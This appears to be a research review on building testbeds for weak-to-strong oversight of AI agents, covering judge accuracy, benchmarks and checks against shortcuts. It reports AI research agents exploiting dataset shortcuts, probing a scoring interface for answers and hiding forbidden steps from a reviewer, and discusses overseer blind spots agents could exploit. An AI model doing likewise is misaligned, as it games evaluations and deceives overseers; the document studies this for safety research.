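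Results on individual benchmarks differed considerably from the averages, however. GPT-5.4 was 8 points better than the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on OSWorld but almost 10 points worse on MobileWorld. The untrained 1-billion-parameter model was far behind on all three benchmarks. Size evidently matters below some level, and above it the effect depends on the task. The figures are plain accuracies, not balanced accuracies.

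A very small judge can learn to evaluate larger agents quite well, which is the important result for weak-to-strong experiments. It did not need a strong probe either. On OSWorld, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge did equally well with a probe of 4 billion parameters (82.1%) and one of 35 billion (82.0%). But the judge learned from correct verdicts, so the result applies to work that somebody can already check. This is an accepted method, as Burns and colleagues also trained their weak supervisors on correct labels. The improvement was also much smaller on the websites (1.3 points) than on the desktop tasks (8.3 points).

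The study has no comparable figure for how often the judges could do the tasks themselves. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 43.9% of 280 OSWorld tasks at least once in four attempts, but a judge isn't scored on the best of several tries.

Sun and colleagues ran a milder test in which Gemini 3 Flash judged recordings of three agents doing web tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 83.9% on its own attempts, 85.3% on those of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.3% on those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger Gemini model was therefore no harder to judge, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' results for mathematics answers. With about 240 attempts per agent, differences of this size could be due to chance. The study's three other judging methods also did worst on Claude's attempts, but they used the same recordings, so this adds little independent evidence.

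### Access or model strength?

Three of the studies changed the judge's access and the judge's model separately. The table shows the effect of each change in percentage points.

| Study and measure | More access | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, accuracy on OSWorld | +4.6 (tools for inspecting the live environment) | up to 2.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash or Doubao Seed 1.8) |
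| Sun and colleagues, balanced accuracy on AndroidWorld | +12.8 (step-by-step inspection instead of the last screenshot) | +1.0 to +1.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Flash) |
| Wang and colleagues, accuracy on OSWorld | +7.9 (two rounds with the probe, trained judge) | +8.2 (GPT-5.4 instead of the 4-billion model, both untrained) |

Among capable models, access mattered more than the choice of model. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models in the first two studies were fairly close in ability. Wang and colleagues compared models much further apart, and on desktop tasks using the stronger model helped about as much as using the probe.

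Part of the apparent benefit of access comes from a better procedure. In Sun's AndroidWorld test, a judge that had full access to the machine and wrote one script scored 5 points higher than a judge given the last screenshot. Exploring the application first and checking the requirements one by one added another 8 points. A better procedure can also help without live access, as the Universal Verifier shows. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an older judging method, agreement with the in-house experts rose from 0.31 to 0.43. With the Universal Verifier's procedure, GPT-5.2 reached 0.64 on the same recordings.

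However, a careful procedure takes a lot of compute. Sun's method used 150,000 to 380,000 tokens (pieces of text or image that a model processes) on each recording, several times as many as three simpler judges used together. A fixed budget for the weak overseer may rule out such methods.

Model strength mattered more on recordings that were harder to judge. Sun and colleagues gave several models the same simple instructions for judging 1,019 recordings with human labels. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 87.0%. On the 284 hardest recordings, the figures were 69.7% and 57.0%. That 12.7-point gap falls to 4.5 points in balanced accuracy. Much of Opus's lead on the hard recordings therefore came from accepting and rejecting attempts in closer to the right proportions, rather than from being better at distinguishing good attempts from bad.

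An experimenter can easily weaken an overseer by taking away its access to the live environment. This reliably makes its verdicts worse, but many of the added mistakes come from evidence it never saw. People who supervise very capable agents may have all the evidence and still not know what to look for. The studies of terminal agents and office work are closer to that situation, because the judges could inspect everything and still missed many errors. But those judges were as strong as the agents they checked, and the trained small judges in Wang's study had learned from correct verdicts. In these studies, only the untrained small judges were weaker than the agent, had full access and had never learned from correct verdicts on similar work. Their accuracy ranged from little better than guessing to about 70%.

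## How can tasks be chosen or built so that checking is hard but the right verdict is known?

Some work is naturally hard to check. For example, two experienced people can read the same research plan and disagree about whether it is good. An experimenter who uses such work gets realistic difficulty without having to add it, but still needs a way to establish the right verdict.

### Research proposals and the people who label them

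*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a benchmark from proposals for AI safety research. A judge sees two proposals and has to pick the one that an experienced safety researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models tested, agreeing with the researcher on 60% of 92 pairs. The others scored within the range expected from guessing. The estimated agreement for other human researchers is 77%.

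Current models find these proposals hard to judge, but it isn't clear how far to trust the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Each label is one researcher's revised preference between two proposals. Baig and colleagues kept a label only if the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart.

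They then compared the labels with the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion. Before discussion or filtering, agreement was 53%, about what guessing would give. Agreement over all the revised preferences was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident researchers and 77% in the final set. The benchmark therefore covers only the minority of cases in which somebody had a clear opinion.

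A short calculation gives an idea of how reliable the labels are. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that the labeller and the outside researchers each recognise it with the same probability q, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77,

which gives q ≈ 0.87. A perfect judge would then score only 87% on the benchmark, and every judge's lead over chance would look about a quarter smaller than it is. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, their errors aren't independent and the labels are worse than this.

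The recorded discussions suggest that some of the disagreement has no right answer. In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which no experiment would settle. In 23%, they expected different experimental results, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and doing the research could settle that. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A reader of *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, the post that presented the benchmark, calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

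The models' low scores seem to come at least partly from applying a different standard than the researchers did, rather than from failing to understand the proposals. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, but its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, which the researchers had been told to disregard. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. These figures are rough because there are so few pairs.

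### Letting the world settle the question

The experimenter can wait for results instead of relying on opinions about whether a choice was good. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a related skill on eight AI research problems. The model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model is judged by the score it reaches and the computing power it needs to reach it.

A weak overseer could compare two research plans for such a problem before anyone runs them, and the measured results would later show which was better. This testbed would be attractive but expensive, since each attempt may use up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. It would also answer a narrower question than *TASTE* considered, because the problem is fixed in advance and the results can't show whether it was worth working on.

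Real-world signals that are easier to collect can be misleading. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations to measure whether the project was a good choice, but says this proxy is probably flawed. A paper may gather citations because it is useful to cite or because its topic is fashionable.

For most weak-to-strong experiments, it is more practical to start with work that somebody can evaluate, then make it hard for the overseer to check.

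### Swapping the instructions of two recordings

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) derived the right verdict from how each item was built. Professional annotators wrote pairs of instructions for computer tasks that were closely related but incompatible in some detail, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording is a success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other, because the person was doing a slightly different task.

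One instruction called for a logo with a triangular accent. In the 115-step recording paired with it, the person draws a pentagon, recolours it and exports the logo. Everything after the drawing goes well, and the result looks complete. A judge can find the mistake only by comparing the shape with the instruction.

This construction makes it hard for a judge to succeed by guessing from appearances. Each recording is initially used once as a success and once as a failure, so a judge that ignores the instruction must accept successes and failures at the same rate. In the earlier notation, a = b, and the balanced accuracy is 50%. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instructions from Qwen 3.6 27B, it accepted 246 of 251 successes and all 273 failures.

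The 425 pairs of instructions produced 850 recordings, and so 850 candidate successes and 850 candidate failures. Reviewers checked whether each recording did what its instruction required. They had concerns about 462 of the candidate successes, of which 135 were kept and 327 dropped after arbitration. They kept all 850 failures. This left 1,373 items, 523 of them successes.

Reviewers couldn't confirm 38% of the recordings, although professionals had made each one for that very instruction, so judging long recordings is evidently hard for people too. Dropping the doubtful recordings makes the remaining successes more trustworthy, but it leaves those 327 recordings appearing only as failures. A judge could therefore score slightly better just by noticing careless work. A strict experimenter can keep only the recordings that appear as both successes and failures.

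The median item has 121 steps, and most tasks involve two applications. The decisive evidence is often in the middle. Given only the instruction and the final screenshot, Qwen 3.6 27B had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. In Sun and colleagues' study, where agents made the attempts, a judge given the last screenshot reached 68 to 78%.

Lù and colleagues also separated hard items from easier ones. They set aside 162 items for developing judges, and had three open models each judge the other 1,211 items eight times. An item went into the hard set if at most 18 of its 24 verdicts were right, which put 528 items in the hard set and 683 in the simple set. The table shows how some of the judges did. Those marked "tools" could open any part of the recording, while the others received the whole recording at once.

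| Judge | Successes accepted, hard set (%) | Failures rejected, hard set (%) | Balanced accuracy, hard set (%) | Balanced accuracy, simple set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tools | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tools | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tools | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.2 | 49.5 | 70.3 | 91.9 |
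| Claude Haiku 4.5, tools | 43.2 | 61.1 | 52.2 | 87.7 |

The best judge reached 80.9% on the hard set, well above guessing but short of perfect. Qwen 3.5 9B looks like a suitable weak overseer because its verdicts are informative but unreliable: it accepts most successes but also about half of the failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 would be a poor choice because its verdicts on the hard set are close to random. Giving judges tools to read the recording more flexibly improved GPT-5.5 by 12 points but made Qwen 3.6 27B worse by 7, so such tools may not help a weak overseer.

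The split will also put mislabeled items in the hard set, because good judges will disagree with their labels. The Qwen team found the same problem with using agents' failures to identify difficult coding tasks. The split also depends on which models did the sorting, but when Lù and colleagues repeated it with each of the three models alone, the judges' ranking hardly changed (the correlations were 0.963 to 0.975).

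The hard set contains few blatant failures. It includes only 20% of the failures in which the person missed the main goal, compared with 48% of those with a misread detail and 52% with a harmful side effect. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one of the side-effect failures, in which the recording showed all the requested project-management work and then an update to a channel read by the entire company.

People made all of the recordings, so the benchmark measures how hard the work is to check but not how hard the tasks are for an agent. This means it can't be used to calculate a generation–verification gap or a PGR. The failures are also all near misses by competent people, with none of the loops, crashes and gradual drift seen in agents. They may resemble the failures of a very capable agent more than those of a typical current one, since a very capable agent would presumably make few clumsy mistakes.

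Recording and review took 6,077.5 hours, or a little over seven hours per recording. Having an agent do the tasks would save the recording time, but a person or a test would still have to establish that each attempt used satisfied its own instruction, because swapping only works for attempts known to have done so.

### Flaws that experts have located

Swapping shows whether a judge rejected a failure, but not whether it did so for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers in which experts have described or marked the mistakes. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

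For the science questions, experts wrote flawed solutions. Other flaws were mistakes that models had made on questions chosen because models got them wrong. Models were also told to insert flaws into solutions, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

Each judge has to decide whether a solution is correct and, if it isn't, identify the error. A language model then compares the judge's explanation with the expert's. A judge that calls every solution flawed would catch all the flawed ones but would fail to identify the errors. Recchia and colleagues also built programming items around arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as correctly calling a program faulty but blaming a line that works.

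A judge that rejects bad work for an irrelevant reason may accept equally bad work when that reason no longer applies. For example, a weak overseer might reject a billing repair that silently skips renewals, but only because of the agent's variable names. Its verdict is correct, but an agent could get the same faulty repair approved by choosing better names.

Expert annotation is slow and expensive, and even experts can't always establish the truth. They marked only 222 of the 319 medical items and 120 of the 192 Lojban items as reliable, meaning that the question and its possible answers were unambiguous. Inserted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than an agent's own mistakes. The strongest models that Recchia and colleagues tested date from 2025, so an experimenter would have to retest which current models still struggle to spot the flaws.

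The datasets contain written solutions rather than trajectories. Inserting a flaw into a trajectory takes more work, because each observation depends on the actions before it. If an expert changes the agent's edit at step 40 so that it stores the wrong date, the output at step 41 may no longer match the program. The experimenter then has to rerun the remaining steps, because otherwise the judge could find the flaw by looking for the mismatch.

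### Withholding information or tools

The easiest way to make checking hard is to withhold information from the overseer. In early experiments on debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. The experimenter knows the right answer from the passage, but the judge has to depend on what the debaters choose to reveal.

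In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) tested whether results from this design carry over to other designs. They used weaker models as judges and stronger ones as debaters, and added tasks in mathematics, programming, logic and image understanding where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges who lacked the passage gave better verdicts after a debate than when answering alone. On the other tasks, the results were mixed.

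This result would make sense if a debater can make up for a judge's missing information more easily than for its missing ability. The debater can quote a sentence the judge hasn't seen, which fills the gap. But if the judge can't follow a proof, showing it the decisive line may not help. Testing only with passages hidden from the judge would therefore have made debate look more effective than it is.

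In agent tasks, experimenters can withhold many things from the checker, such as the terminal, the final files, some of the screenshots, or time. This makes checking harder without changing the correct verdict, and it takes no extra work. But many of the checker's errors then come from missing evidence rather than poor judgment, as with judges denied the live environment.

### Overseers with deliberate blind spots

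A more controlled method is to build the overseer's mistakes by hand. Suppose the billing repair has to meet six requirements, and the experimenter has a test for each. The correct verdict R is 1 only if all six tests pass. The overseer's verdict V is 1 if the first four pass, so it ignores the last two.

This overseer never rejects a good repair, so a is 100%. It accepts exactly the failures that violate only the fifth or sixth requirement. If 28 of 80 failures do, b is 35% and balanced accuracy is 82.5%. The experimenter can weaken the overseer by removing another test, and knows why it makes each mistake.

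The overseer should skip the same two of the six requirements every time. An agent then earns nothing extra by satisfying those two, so the overseer's errors are systematic, which is the kind that makes weak oversight difficult. If the overseer instead skipped two requirements at random each time, it would accept a repair that violates a single requirement only a third of the time, and an agent would still earn three times as much by satisfying all six.

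Blind spots can also make an overseer too strict, because an overseer that skips some of the evidence for success will reject good work. Experimenters who want to study reward hacking mainly need overseers that skip some of the faults and so accept bad work. An assistant that points out faults can help an overseer that overlooks them, but not one that already sees them and wrongly considers them unimportant.

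Combining separate tests in a short program is a more reliable way to create an overseer with a blind spot than telling a language model to ignore something, such as dates. The model may notice a date problem anyway, or become worse at unrelated parts of the task, so the experimenter no longer knows what the overseer can detect. However, the program is a much simpler overseer than any person. It doesn't misread long trajectories, and a persuasive closing message has no effect on it.

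### Does imposed difficulty resemble real difficulty?

With tasks like these, the experimenter decides in advance what the overseer will get wrong, so a method for improving oversight might do well simply because it supplies what the experimenter removed. Following Kenton and colleagues, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) similarly argues that the gap between judge and debater should ideally come from several abilities rather than from hidden information alone. Very capable AI systems will probably differ from people in many ways at once, including reasoning, creativity and knowledge of facts.

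The reply is that only designs like these provide a known right verdict. The experimenter must always know something that the overseer doesn't, and so always imposes some of the difficulty of checking.

I don't think the reply settles the matter, because designs differ in how much they restrict the overseer. A hidden test suite withholds only the answer. If the overseer has the whole trajectory and a terminal, and still accepts a bad repair, the mistake is its own. Cutting off the terminal or programming a blind spot restricts the overseer far more. Waiting for the results of research adds almost no restriction, though it is slow and expensive. Experimenters should generally prefer a less capable overseer with good access to a capable one with poor access. Blind spots are still useful for studying how a method responds to one particular kind of error, because natural mistakes mix several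 kinds.

If two designs give different results, as in the debate experiments, this suggests that the result depends on why the overseer was weak and that a claim about oversight in general would be premature.

### Turning the billing repair into a suitable task

An overseer that can run the tests has nothing to judge in the original 29 February crash repair task. The figures below are invented, but each change to the task uses an element of the designs above.

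The instruction needs attention first. "Stop the crash" doesn't specify what should happen in years without a 29 February, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a repair is right. The experimenter therefore writes down the requirements:

- In ordinary years, the subscription renews on 28 February.
- In the next leap year, it renews on 29 February again.
- The customer pays exactly once a year.
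- Existing invoices stay as they are.

These requirements make the task harder to check without making it vague. A natural mistake is to replace the stored date with 28 February. The crash disappears and the next three renewals are correct, but the subscription never returns to 29 February. The error shows up in the program's output only if somebody simulates a renewal in a later leap year.

The experimenter then writes hidden tests that run the program through eight simulated years. These tests should reject the broken program and accept one known repair. They should also accept a second correct repair that works differently, and reject several wrong ones, including the repair that changes the stored date and the one that skips the renewal.

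Next, the strong agent attempts the task 20 times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the experimenter can't use the task to test whether an overseer distinguishes good repairs from bad ones, and has to adjust it. Suppose that 12 attempts succeed and 8 fail, with most of the failures caused by the stored date. This mixture is usable, and the agent produced the failures itself. One task isn't enough, so the experimenter prepares 40 in the same way.

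The overseer receives the instruction, the trajectory and the repaired program. It doesn't receive the tests, and it has no internet access, because the original project's repair may be online. The experimenter tries several access rules on the same attempts:

| What the overseer may use | Successes accepted (%) | Failures accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 95 | 5 | 95 |
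| Trajectory and terminal, unlimited commands | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| Trajectory and terminal, ten commands | 85 | 55 | 65 |
| Closing message only | 80 | 76 | 52 |

The first row is the original task, and in the last the overseer is almost guessing. Either of the middle rows could work. Ten commands are enough to run the program and try a few dates, but not to try every year, so the overseer has to think of testing the next leap year. If a smaller model with unlimited commands also scored 65%, it would be the better choice, because its mistakes would come from limited ability rather than a cap on commands.

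Swapping the instruction can add failures whose verdict is certain. The experimenter writes a second version in which the subscription renews on 1 March in ordinary years, along with a matching set of tests. A repair that passes one set must fail the other. But an agent, unlike the annotators who made the recordings for *AgentHorizon*, writes about its work. If its closing message mentions 28 February and the instruction specifies 1 March, the overseer can catch the failure just by comparing two sentences. The experimenter should remove such messages from the swapped items, along with code comments that repeat the instruction, and report these items separately from the agent's real failures.

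The overseer also has to attempt the 40 tasks itself, with the same limit of ten commands for trying out the program. Suppose it succeeds on 25% of them. When it checked the agent's work under that limit, it accepted 85% of successful attempts and 55% of failed ones, a difference of 30 points, so checking is only slightly easier for it than doing the tasks. With the hidden tests, the difference was 90 points.

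## How can one tell that a testbed really tests weak oversight?

In the billing testbed, a weak overseer limited to ten commands reached a balanced accuracy of 65%. This could be because the work is hard to check, but there are other possible explanations. The overseer might be recognising failures by their length, or some of the hidden tests might be wrong, so that it loses points for correct verdicts.

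The best-documented example of such problems is the automated weak-to-strong researcher that Wen, Qiu and colleagues built at Anthropic. They made three testbeds, worked hard to remove shortcuts, and then let AI agents try to raise the score. The agents found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted.

### Three testbeds for judging single answers

In each testbed, the model makes a binary judgment. In the chat testbed, it picks the better of two replies. In the other two, it judges whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. Wen and colleagues tested every method on two sets of questions, one that resembled the training data and one that differed from it (out-of-distribution). The second set should expose methods that rely on quirks of the training data.

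| Testbed | Training and ordinary test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 |
| Code verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair for the gap in ability and because both models were small enough to train in under two hours. They also checked that a model couldn't solve the testbeds by remembering its original training data. In the code testbed, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't predict the verdict from the difficulty alone.

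The agents in this study were the researchers, not the supervised model, which judged single answers and never saw a trajectory. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about checking an agent's work, but its problems can also arise with trajectories.

### From 0.23 to 0.97

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat testbed, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

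The 0.97 is somewhat optimistic because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some of them trained with many random seeds (different random starting points) and kept the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

Results on new data were mixed. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods from the chat testbed to mathematics and code, adjusting only the methods' settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's ability to judge without training, which was much worse for code.

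The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat testbed and was not the one that had reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge because they only asked it to choose between two replies with a single token. One failed attempt is limited evidence, but it fits their observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

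It is also unclear how much of the high PGR came from the weak model's supervision. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, first searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones, without using any labels. It then used the weak labels to determine which side of the pattern meant "true" and to help choose training examples. After briefly training the model on those examples, the method trained it further by rewarding confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. The study explicitly allowed this, and it is a legitimate way to draw out a strong model's knowledge. But if a method does nearly as well without the weak labels, its PGR is little help in judging how good an overseer's verdicts need to be.

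### The shortcuts

On mathematics and code, the agents found ways to predict the correct verdicts without using the weak model's labels or the strong model's knowledge.

In the math testbed, the most frequent answer to a problem was often right. If five of eight solutions to a problem end in 12, an agent can mark those five as correct and the other three as wrong without reading the reasoning. Majority voting, a respectable way for a model to choose among its own answers, therefore made the teacher unnecessary in this testbed.

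Wen and colleagues mixed solutions from several language models in the code testbed so that no single model's style would dominate. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and then which groups contained more correct solutions. Models that were better at programming were more likely to write correct solutions, so the agent could identify the model instead of judging the code.

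Other agents wrote tests and ran the solutions. This checked the work but bypassed both the teacher and the student. The billing example with a PGR of 0.98 had the same problem, since the overseer could run the hidden tests.

Some agents also attacked the scoring interface, using its feedback to learn about the correct answers. Limiting the number of submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating. In an August 2026 follow-up, also titled *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an automated reviewer had to approve each method before it ran. The researchers still excluded 2.4% of methods for cheating, including some with a forbidden step concealed from the reviewer.

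### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed them

Methods that exploited these patterns in mathematics and code also did well on the out-of-distribution tests, probably because these tests changed the questions but not how the answers were collected. The harder programming problems came from the same collection as the easier ones. If the same models wrote the solutions, each model could still be identified by its style, and the better models would still be right more often. Similarly, the most frequent answer can remain a good guess when the problems come from a different competition.

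An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut relies on. For the code testbed, the test solutions could come from models that wrote none of the training solutions, or each model could contribute equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. For mathematics, the experimenter could keep one right and one wrong solution per problem, so that neither answer is more frequent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) filtered a set of school mathematics problems this way.

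An experimenter can break only the patterns they know about. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, as they did when they moved two methods from chat to mathematics and code. The agents had developed those methods on chat, so they couldn't have designed them around the shortcuts in the other two testbeds. The strong model might still have picked up some of the same patterns during training, so the transfer results are good evidence but not proof.

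### Five checks

These problems suggest five checks to run before trusting a testbed. The checks draw on this case and other studies of faulty labels and judges, but they are not a published protocol.

| Check | Result in a sound testbed | Result that disqualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the weak overseer's balanced accuracy | Clearly above 50% and clearly below the best available judge | Close to 50% or to the best judge |
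| Train baselines that see only length, source or instruction | About 50% | Nearly as accurate as the overseer, or better |
| Give the overseer the tools it lacks | A large rise in accuracy | Little or no rise |
| Replace the overseer's errors with random ones at the same rates | A clearly different result after training | The same result |
| Have experts judge a sample with ample time | Experts nearly always recover the labels | Experts often reject the labels or disagree with one another |

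### Is the overseer's accuracy in a useful range?

The first check is whether the overseer's verdicts are more accurate than chance but well short of perfect, as required earlier. The 65% in the billing testbed meets this requirement.

However, the same average can result from two different situations. The overseer might score about 65% on every task, or it might score 80% on half of the tasks and 50% on the rest. In the second case, the experiment partly tests whether skills carry over from tasks the overseer can check to tasks it can't. Both situations are worth studying, but an experimenter should calculate the overseer's accuracy on each task to know which one the testbed contains.

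### Can a judge succeed without looking at the work?

The second check is for shortcuts. The experimenter trains a simple program to predict the correct verdicts from a single superficial feature of each attempt, then tests it on other tasks. If it does well, a strong model could learn the same pattern instead of learning to judge the attempts.

Length is an obvious feature to try, since a judge that rejected long trajectories would often beat guessing. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed trajectories were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that they were longer for all 19 agents it examined, by 14% to 112%.

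This is partly because agents take longer on harder tasks and also fail at them more often. When *Beyond Resolution Rates* compared agents on 416 tasks that only some of them had solved, the pattern reversed, and the successful agents took about 10% more steps. An experimenter should therefore check how length relates to success both across all attempts and among attempts at the same task. Otherwise the two effects could cancel out and hide a shortcut.

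A baseline that sees only the instruction can't judge the attempt, but it can still score well by estimating how difficult the task is. In the earlier worked example, the judge that accepted every attempt at an easy task scored 81.3%. Wen and colleagues prevented this in the code testbed by balancing the verdicts at each difficulty level. With agents, the experimenter can go further and keep equal numbers of successes and failures for each task.

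When a testbed mixes attempts by several agents, a judge can score well just by knowing which agent made each attempt. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and another in 30 of 100. A judge that accepts everything from the first agent and nothing from the second accepts 80 of the 110 successes (73%) and 20 of the 90 failures (22%). Its balanced accuracy is 75%, ten points higher than that of the weak overseer in the billing testbed.

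A judge may well be able to recognise which agent produced a trajectory. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examined 143,209 trajectories and found that behaviour profiles distinguished between agents even across projects and programming languages. Each profile combines many trajectories, so attributing a single one may be harder. A judge may also learn to recognise signs of editing if most failures in a testbed contain a flaw that somebody inserted.

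These baselines can only detect shortcuts that the experimenter thinks of, but AI agents like those of Wen and colleagues could search for others. The experimenter could give the agents the testbed without the overseer's verdicts and ask them to score as high as they can. A high score would mean either that the testbed has a shortcut or that the strong model can already do the judging unaided. Either way, a high PGR on that testbed would not be evidence of successful oversight.

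A testbed can be too clean. Canavan and colleagues argue that common test sets make methods for working with poor supervision look better than they are, partly because the sets rarely contain features that are more noticeable to a model than the truth. They added such features to mathematics solutions, for example a character in the prompt who agrees with one solution, and chose at random whether the right or wrong solution got the feature. The methods performed worse when the most noticeable of these features were present.

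Real trajectories contain confident closing messages and tidy code, sometimes alongside bad work. The experimenter should keep such features but make sure they don't reveal whether the work is good. Canavan and colleagues also found that methods performed worse when the training data were very unbalanced, for instance when 99% of computer commands were safe and 1% were malicious. A balanced testbed helps rule out shortcuts, but overseers of real agents may see failures much less often.

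### Do the missing tools help?

If an overseer makes mistakes because the work is hard to check, making the checking easier should remove many of them. In the billing testbed, balanced accuracy rose from 65% to 80% when the overseer could run unlimited commands, and to 95% when it could run the hidden tests. A sound testbed should produce a large rise like this. If accuracy had barely changed, the experimenter would have to suspect ambiguous instructions, wrong labels, or an overseer too weak to use the tools.

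Half of the 30-point rise came from lifting the limit on commands, which suggests that restricted access caused about half of the difficulty.

The hidden tests are the least informative tool for this purpose, because they also produced the labels. An overseer that runs them will agree with the labels even if the tests are wrong. A better check also gives the overseer a tool unconnected to the labels, such as a program that simulates eight years of renewals and prints the dates and charges. The overseer must then judge whether those dates meet the requirements. If its verdicts move towards the labels, that is some evidence that the labels are right.

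### Does the pattern of errors matter?

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic errors by a judge. Errors are random if, among attempts that deserve the same verdict, they don't depend on the task or the response. Systematic errors do, so a model may learn to trigger or avoid them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning, concludes that whether errors are random or systematic matters more than the error rate.

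To test whether it matters which attempts the overseer misjudges in a given testbed, the experimenter replaces the overseer with a random process that has the same acceptance rates. In the billing testbed, the overseer accepted 85% of successes and 55% of failures, so the random process accepts each at those rates, drawing a new verdict for each attempt. The experimenter then trains one copy of the strong agent on the overseer's verdicts and another on the random ones. The random process has to match both acceptance rates, not just overall accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which accepting bad work did more harm than rejecting good work, even though the difference between the two acceptance rates was the same.

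The reward formula implies that the agent with the randomly wrong verdicts should usually do better. The original weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI included a similar comparison on classification tasks. The strong model became substantially more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but improved little when the labels were equally inaccurate and it could predict the errors exactly.

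If both agents are equally good after training, the testbed only shows how well training works despite noise. But training may also have been too short for the agent to discover what the overseer misses, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with a longer run before rejecting the testbed.

The experimenter can run a preliminary test without any training by sorting the failures by type and calculating how often the overseer accepts each type. Suppose that five of every eight failures change the stored renewal date, and that the overseer accepts 80% of those but 13% of the others, which gives the 55% overall. The random process accepts 55% of both types. The overseer evidently has a blind spot for the stored date, which an agent could learn to exploit.

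### When wrong labels look like hard checking

All of these checks depend on labels that may themselves be wrong. Suppose that a share *e* of the attempts labelled as successes are really failures, and the same share of those labelled as failures are really successes. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the overseer's, its measured balanced accuracy is

50% + (1 − 2*e*) × (true balanced accuracy − 50%).

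If 20% of the labels are wrong, an overseer that is 75% accurate appears to be 65% accurate, and a perfect overseer appears to be 80% accurate. The experimenter would conclude that the work is harder to check than it is.

Label errors of this kind don't change PGR on average in a classification testbed. They pull every accuracy towards 50% by the same factor, so the numerator and denominator of PGR shrink together. A PGR that looks reasonable is therefore no evidence that the labels are good. But if the errors follow a rule that some models also follow, PGR can change.

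The problem gets worse when an experimenter deliberately collects difficult items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) studied this with ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose contents classifiers have to name. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images that classifiers fail on. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. The figure was 28% among images that one common classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were what someone collecting hard images would want, with one labelled object, the correct label, and no classifier able to name it.

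Guo describes the effect with the formula

θ = π*c*/*f*.

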